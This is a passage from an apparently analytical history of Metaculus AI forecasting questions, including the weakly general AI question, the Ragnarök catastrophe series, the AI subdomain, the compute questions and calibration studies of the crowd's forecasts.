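A forecast can also jump without any advance in AI. A news story may bring in users who are more optimistic than the existing ones, or users may reread the criteria and decide the test is easier than they thought. A real leap in ability would barely change the forecast if users already expected it. In October 2024 the forecast was 97.5%, so the odds could triple only if it rose above 99.1%.

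Users could also change their minds completely about human-level AI without resolving Besiroglu's question, if they did so gradually. If the parity forecast was about 60% when he wrote the question, its odds had risen 26-fold by October 2024, nearly enough for three triplings. Spread evenly over six years, this would be an increase of less than 10% every two months.

In October 2024, 526 forecasters gave a tripling an 80% chance. The question apparently had not resolved by December 2025, when a Manifold market that will copy its result was still open at 76%. The criteria require both the community prediction and a second aggregate to triple, but Metaculus has since retired the second aggregate. If only the community prediction tripled, an administrator would have to decide how to resolve the question.

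### From parity to "weakly general" AI

On 18 January 2020 Aguirre returned to the subject with a date question. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when the public would first learn of a single system that could pass four tests. According to the text in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), the system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
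- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande dataset;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

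The Turing test and the Winograd schemas resemble two of the 2017 Milestones, while the mathematics and video game tests are new. The human standard is lower than in the parity question. Aguirre wrote that a typical college-educated person could easily complete all four tests, whereas the parity examination calls for graduate students from leading universities.

He also required the system to be "unified", which rules out four specialised programs behind a single menu. It should, for example, be able to explain its answer to a mathematics problem or describe what it is doing in the game. The question can resolve through a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. In a dispute, Aguirre and two AI experts of his choosing would decide by majority vote.

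The 2020 question accepts an equivalent Turing test or dataset, so it can still resolve if a contest ends. Two narrower questions without this flexibility, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema challenge* (Anthony, 2018) and *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (Metaculus, 2021), each depended on a particular contest or prize, and both resolved as Ambiguous.

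Many readers have taken the forecast as a date for AGI, and an earlier version of the text defined such a system as "an artificial general intelligence". Critics objected that AI had almost solved each of the four tasks separately, and that a system that could do all four would still be far from automating all human work. They also doubted that every forecaster had read the criteria. The critics are right about the label, because a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to run a business or do original research.

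The argument for the criteria is that people can check whether a system meets them. Aguirre had said in 2017 that when the time comes, everyone should agree on whether a predicted event has happened, and few broader definitions of AGI would allow that. The tests are also harder in combination than they look. To play the video game, a system that can talk and do mathematics must also learn an unfamiliar skill from limited practice. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail.

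Aguirre told Filan that it makes quite a big difference to work on AI safety whether the Metaculus date for AGI is 2030 or 2035. The forecast for weakly general AI has often moved by much more than five years:

| Time of reading | Median date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | About 20 |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Spring 2022 | 2036 | About 350 |
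| July 2023 | 2026 | 747 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | About 1,700 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | About 1,700 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | About 1,800 |

The readings for early 2020 and July 2023 come from The Decoder. The first median came from only about 20 forecasters, so a few new ones could have moved it by years. Even in spring 2022, when the median date moved six years closer, the number of forecasters grew by a quarter in a month. New AI results came out at about the same time, and the median alone doesn't show how much of the shift came from people changing their minds and how much from people who had just joined.

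The later figures are steadier, but the Metaculus forecast still moved by about nine months between June and October 2026. In October the median was 3 September 2027, with half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029, and the question was still open. The start of that range had already passed, which is possible because the question resolves to the date when a qualifying system and its abilities became public, even if the judges recognise it only later. Some of the probability may therefore belong to systems that already exist.

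## The question writers of 2018 and 2019 and the accuracy of the forecasts

Most of the early AI questions asked when machines would reach a given level of ability. In October 2018 Tamay Besiroglu, who also wrote the odds-tripling question, began a series on whether AI or another danger would kill a large part of humanity. By spring 2019 Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber were working with a smaller group of forecasters on AI questions, many of which would resolve sooner. Researchers later used questions from these years and newer ones to check whether the crowd had expected too much from AI.

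### The Ragnarök series

Besiroglu named the series after the battle in Norse mythology that ends the world. He split the risk from AI into three questions:

1. **Catastrophe:** will the human population fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100?
2. **Cause:** if such a catastrophe occurs, will a failure of AI be responsible?
3. **Near-extinction:** if AI causes a catastrophe, will it reduce the population by 95% or more?

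The catastrophe question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), opened on 11 October 2018 under Besiroglu's username. The question about the cause, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), opened two days later. The near-extinction question, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), opened on 13 January 2019. Other questions in the series covered nuclear war, biotechnology, climate change and nanotechnology.

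In October 2024, the page for Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* showed community predictions of 30% for a catastrophe, 37% for AI as the cause and 68% for near-extinction. Each question after the first is conditional on a yes to the one before, so multiplying the three probabilities gives the probability of a near-extinction caused by AI.

0.30 × 0.37 × 0.68 ≈ 0.075

The crowd therefore gave an 11% chance (0.30 × 0.37) to an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. It thought about two in three such catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, which implies a 7.5% chance of AI killing nearly everyone by 2100.

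The 7.5% figure can change a lot for little reason. A year later, the near-extinction forecast had dropped from 68% to 30%, which by itself would cut the figure to 3.3%, yet the number of forecasters had risen only from 226 to 304. When there were 241 forecasters, the median was 45% and the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 13% to 86%. When forecasters are this divided, few forecasts lie near the median, so a small number of new forecasters can move it a long way.

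Different people also answered each question, and nobody reconciled the answers across questions. At one point the probabilities for seven possible causes added up to 132%. The total can validly exceed 100%, because two catastrophes with different causes could both happen by 2100. But if the causes were mutually exclusive, scaling the probabilities to add up to 100% would lower AI's share from 34% to 26%.

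Besiroglu's own summaries used the weighted Metaculus prediction instead. An early version of Tamay's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, from when the questions had nearly 2,000 predictions, gave these chances by 2100:

| Danger | Catastrophe | Near-extinction | Share of catastrophes that become near-extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4.18% | 0.29% | 7% |
| Biotechnology | 4.18% | 0.17% | 4% |
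| AI | 3.99% | 1.88% | 47% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 1.71% | 0.02% | 1% |

In the forecasts, AI was slightly less likely than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, but more than six times as likely to cause near-extinction. The difference comes entirely from the last column, which is based on the question that users later disagreed about so widely. The estimates also depended on how the predictions were aggregated. At one point the community predictions implied a 12% chance of near-extinction from all causes together, while the Metaculus predictions implied less than 4%.

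### Forecasts that nobody can score for decades

The AI questions in the series stay open until about 2100, and some users doubted that anyone had a reason to answer them carefully. One wrote, half in jest, that the best strategy was to forecast the lowest possible chance of extinction, because the forecaster would earn the most points if humanity survived and nobody would care about the score if it didn't.

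Another user replied that the points were worth almost nothing either way. He put the chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100 at 6%, the chance that a present user will be alive at 1%, and the chance that such a user would still care at 15%. Multiplied together, these give about one in 11,000, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the points. This is a good answer to the worry about cheating, but it does not show that users put much effort into their forecasts, since a careful answer also earns them nothing for decades. The joke also applies more strongly to questions that resolve within a user's lifetime.

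Forecasters have suggested asking what people will believe in five years. Someone who thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5% should expect their later estimate to average 5%, even if they expect to learn more by then. If they knew it would go up, they should raise it now. A question about the crowd's forecast in 2024 can therefore substitute for one about 2100, and it resolves in 2024. Metaculus had a question of this kind, on whether its users would continue to predict a catastrophic risk from AI. But forecasters do well on such a question by agreeing with a later crowd, which may be just as wrong.

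### The AI subdomain

In spring 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI and other long-term risks, gave Lagerros $27,000. According to the fund's *April 2019* (2019), he planned a private platform where researchers in AI safety and policy could get forecasts from people about as good as superforecasters. Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the grant, mentions in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019) that Metaculus was helping Lagerros and Goldhaber set up a private version of the site for AI. The fund also gave Aguirre $70,000 for Metaculus itself, which had about 10,000 registered users. Aguirre had asked for $150,000, and Habryka was concerned that nobody worked on the site full-time.

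The private version became the AI subdomain, ai.metaculus.com. Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy writes in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) that Metaculus ran the subdomain's questions in late 2019 and early 2020, with a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. The subdomain must have started earlier, because one question was about the largest AI training run by mid-2019, and a commenter on another, probably writing around April 2019, described 1 July 2020 as about 15 months away. Prieto's dates may describe the period when most of the questions he scored were open.

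#### Why good questions were scarce

Lagerros and Goldhaber found that a single question could take many hours to write and test, and often still missed what they wanted to know. For example, "Will there be a slow take-off?", meaning a gradual rise of powerful AI, is an important question but too vague to settle. A more precise version asks whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year, but the answer may be decades away. Whether someone would match AlphaStar with less than $10,000 of computing by the end of 2020 could be settled soon, but the answer would reveal little about the take-off.

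They also thought that forecasting AI might take thousands of questions. AI Impacts had published about 140 articles. If that was a tenth of what it needed, and each article contained between 1 and 30 uncertain claims, there would be 1,400 to 42,000 claims to forecast. The Good Judgment Project had answered about 500 questions in four years. The fraction of articles already published and the number of claims per article are guesses, but even the low estimate is almost three times the project's total.

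#### A dictionary, a council and a database

Their answer was to do the difficult work once and let everyone reuse it. In *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, Terraform and Goldhaber introduced three tools for this purpose. (Terraform appears to be Lagerros's username.)

The first was a dictionary of terms, the *Technical AI Forecasting Dictionary*, which Lagerros and Goldhaber say they made with users of the subdomain and with money from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity. A job counts as "automatable", for example, when a machine can outperform the median employee after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. By this definition, an elevator operator's job was automatable in 2019, but an ambulance driver's was not. Question writers could cite a numbered version of the dictionary, so that a later change in a definition would not change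 what people had forecast. The definitions are arbitrary in places, and the cost limit is very high, but using the same definition in two questions gives the term the same meaning in both.

A council of AI researchers would settle questions that an administrator could not. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman strength at Othello by playing only against itself. DeepMind's methods for Go could very probably do this, but the prediction would fail if nobody tried. The council could instead judge whether it was 95% confident that the available technology would succeed. It could have settled Aguirre's parity question in the same way. But users would then have to forecast the judges' opinions as well as the progress of AI.

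The database contained 76 ready-made questions with detailed resolution criteria and a rating of how well each one avoided known faults. Lagerros and Goldhaber described several of these faults:

- An event can meet the wording without having the intended meaning. If the US government rescued General Motors by nationalising it, a question about nationalising an AI laboratory might resolve Yes, because the company has a self-driving research division.
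- The outcome can depend on something unimportant. They used the Angry Birds contest as an example: few people were working on it and results had even got worse, so a forecast was mostly about whether a capable team would enter.
- A threshold can be badly chosen. The date when machines can do 100% of jobs may be much later than the date for 99.999%, because of a few odd jobs that hardly matter.

One question in the database asked whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. It could resolve Yes if a network reached that score on a named set of DeepMind problems, if the council was 95% sure that a competent laboratory could do it, or if a network did equally well on a comparable test. The alternatives prevented a false No if researchers moved on to a different test. They also meant that three people might have to study the evidence before forecasters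 were scored. The subdomain later had trouble finding people to resolve even ordinary questions.

### Forecasting computing power

Some of the most popular questions were about computing power, because large training runs had produced many of the recent results in AI and because operations are easy to count in principle. Metaculus twice asked whether anyone would train an AI with as many operations as Avogadro's number, about 6.02 × 10²³, which is the number of atoms in 12 grams of carbon. AI researchers usually count in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day:

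1. One day has 86,400 seconds, so a petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.
2. Dividing 6.02 × 10²³ by this gives about 7,000 petaflop/s-days.

The 141 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* gave a 40% chance that this would happen by the end of 2018, and the question resolved No. The version for the end of 2019, Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019), opened on 17 January 2019. Its 68 forecasters gave a 70% chance. It also resolved No, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.49.

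The growth of the largest training runs supported a high forecast. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in late 2017, had used about 1,800 petaflop/s-days, and forecasters on the subdomain thought the largest runs were growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, the record would have passed 7,000 petaflop/s-days in seven months. But new records came only about once a year, so a date extrapolated from a smooth curve could easily be off by a year or more.

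AlphaStar probably encouraged the forecasters too. DeepMind announced it a week after the second question opened, and one estimate used on the subdomain put its training at 28,000 petaflop/s-days, four times the threshold. The question still resolved No, so either the estimate was much too high or the evidence did not satisfy the criteria. Outsiders could easily check a match result that DeepMind announced, but they had to estimate the number of training operations from incomplete descriptions of the hardware. The question closed to forecasts on 15 March, nine and a half months before its deadline.

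The subdomain's forecasters tried to do better by working together. In one online workshop they considered whether, by 2024, there would have been a two-year interval in which the largest training run did not double. They gave first estimates, spent half an hour collecting arguments in a shared document, discussed them and forecast again. Someone found that the record had at least doubled in four of the five two-year periods between 2012 and 2018, which suggests a 20% chance of failure in any one period. But the question covered about five years, and a failure in any two-year interval would count. Even two separate intervals would give

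1 − 0.8² = 36%

One participant raised this point. Three of them still finished at 14%, 20% and 25%. The forecasters may have had good reasons to expect faster growth than the history suggested, and five periods are a very small sample.

### Did the crowd expect too much?

For *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021), Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, collected 259 AI questions to check the accuracy of the forecasts. Of these, 169 came from the main site and 90 from the subdomain. He used the community prediction a quarter of the way from each question's opening to its closing, so that late forecasts on nearly settled questions would not inflate the measured accuracy. At that point the median question had 39 predictions on the main site and 12 on the subdomain.

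The clearest result came from 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The median forecasts added up to about 17.5 expected events, but only 11 happened. If the forecasts had been accurate and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer events would have been 2.5%. Using the more cautious lower-quartile forecasts, it would have been 25%. Progress on different AI questions tends to speed up or slow down together, so Dillon treated the 2.5% as a lower bound and the result as weak evidence that users expected too much. The questions were also short, with a median of 77 days, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts for 2040 or 2100.

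The crowd's lean towards Yes did not show up in the Brier score, which was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected from perfectly calibrated forecasts. A crowd can lean towards Yes throughout and still get the expected score, because the effects of overestimating low and high probabilities can cancel out. If events forecast at 30% happen only 20% of the time, the average score is 0.17, better than the expected 0.21. If events forecast at 70% happen only 60% of the time, the score is worse than expected by the same amount. A forecaster who gave every question 27%, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.196, though nobody could have known that share in advance.

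Date questions are harder to judge, because the first to resolve are naturally those where the event came early. Six of the seven that had resolved did so before the crowd's median date. Dillon therefore looked at all 41, including the unresolved ones, and asked how likely the crowd had thought it that each event would have happened by then:

| Crowd's chance that it would have happened | Questions | Happened |
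|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

If the forecasts had been accurate, roughly six to eight of the events in the first three rows would have happened, but four did. This again suggests that users expected events too soon, though another event may have happened without anyone resolving its question.

Forecasts on questions with numerical answers were overconfident. Of the 16 questions, progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight. Only two answers fell inside the crowd's middle 50% range, where about eight should have been. If the ranges had been right and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer would have been about 1 in 500. Both were counts of research papers, which usually follow a steady trend. Some of the misses had causes outside AI research, such as a rise in the price of graphics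 chips when people bought them to mine bitcoin.

Prieto found no such lean in the subdomain's questions. By 2023, 34 of them had resolved, 23 with yes-or-no answers and 11 with numerical ones. The forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, and there was very weak evidence that the yes-or-no forecasts were too cautious. On the numerical questions, where a flat curve scores 0, the average log score was 1.77, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus.

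A test on a sample this small could easily miss a bias like the one in the earlier study. If 23 forecasts were too high by the same proportion, users would expect about 10 events and see about 6, a gap only 1.7 times the usual random variation. The methods also differed. Prieto normally used the Metaculus prediction at closing, which benefited from later news and weighting by track record. The two samples may also share some questions, so they may not be fully independent checks.

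Both studies extend past 2019. Dillon's includes any AI question that had resolved by mid-2021 and does not separate the older ones. Prieto's subdomain sample matches the period more closely, but some of its questions opened in 2020.

Unresolved questions are a greater problem. The person who wrote many of them told Dillon that he would soon resolve up to 40 overdue questions on the subdomain, but he had not done so 18 months later. The study included about that many yes-or-no questions in total. The missing questions could bias the result in either direction. An administrator may notice an AI breakthrough and resolve its question at once, but forget a question where nothing happened, which would make the crowd look too cautious. Questions with a simple published answer may also be easier to forecast and to resolve.

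### What the writers did next

Besiroglu (2019) published an update in the *Ragnarök series* on the project's anniversary, with a new tool for displaying the risks. He continued to revise the estimates for several years, and his figure for near-extinction from AI rose from 1.56% in June 2022 to 3.39% in September 2023. David Manheim, another forecasting researcher, continued to develop the dictionary. Aguirre wrote the question about weakly general AI in January 2020.

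Matthew Barnett was also writing AI questions by then. Barnett (2020) asked *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026*. Parameters are the adjustable values in a model, and their number is another measure of its size. The crowd gave this a 90% chance, and the question resolved Yes in March 2022, almost four years before the deadline.

Metaculus later ran a larger AI tournament for Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* records a $100,000 contract from July 2019 for work on forecasting machine learning. The tournament began in December 2020, with $50,000 in prizes according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress Discussion*. When Prieto analysed it in 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. The forecasts on those questions showed no overall bias, but users had expected too little progress on AI benchmarks and too much growth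 in computing power and research papers.
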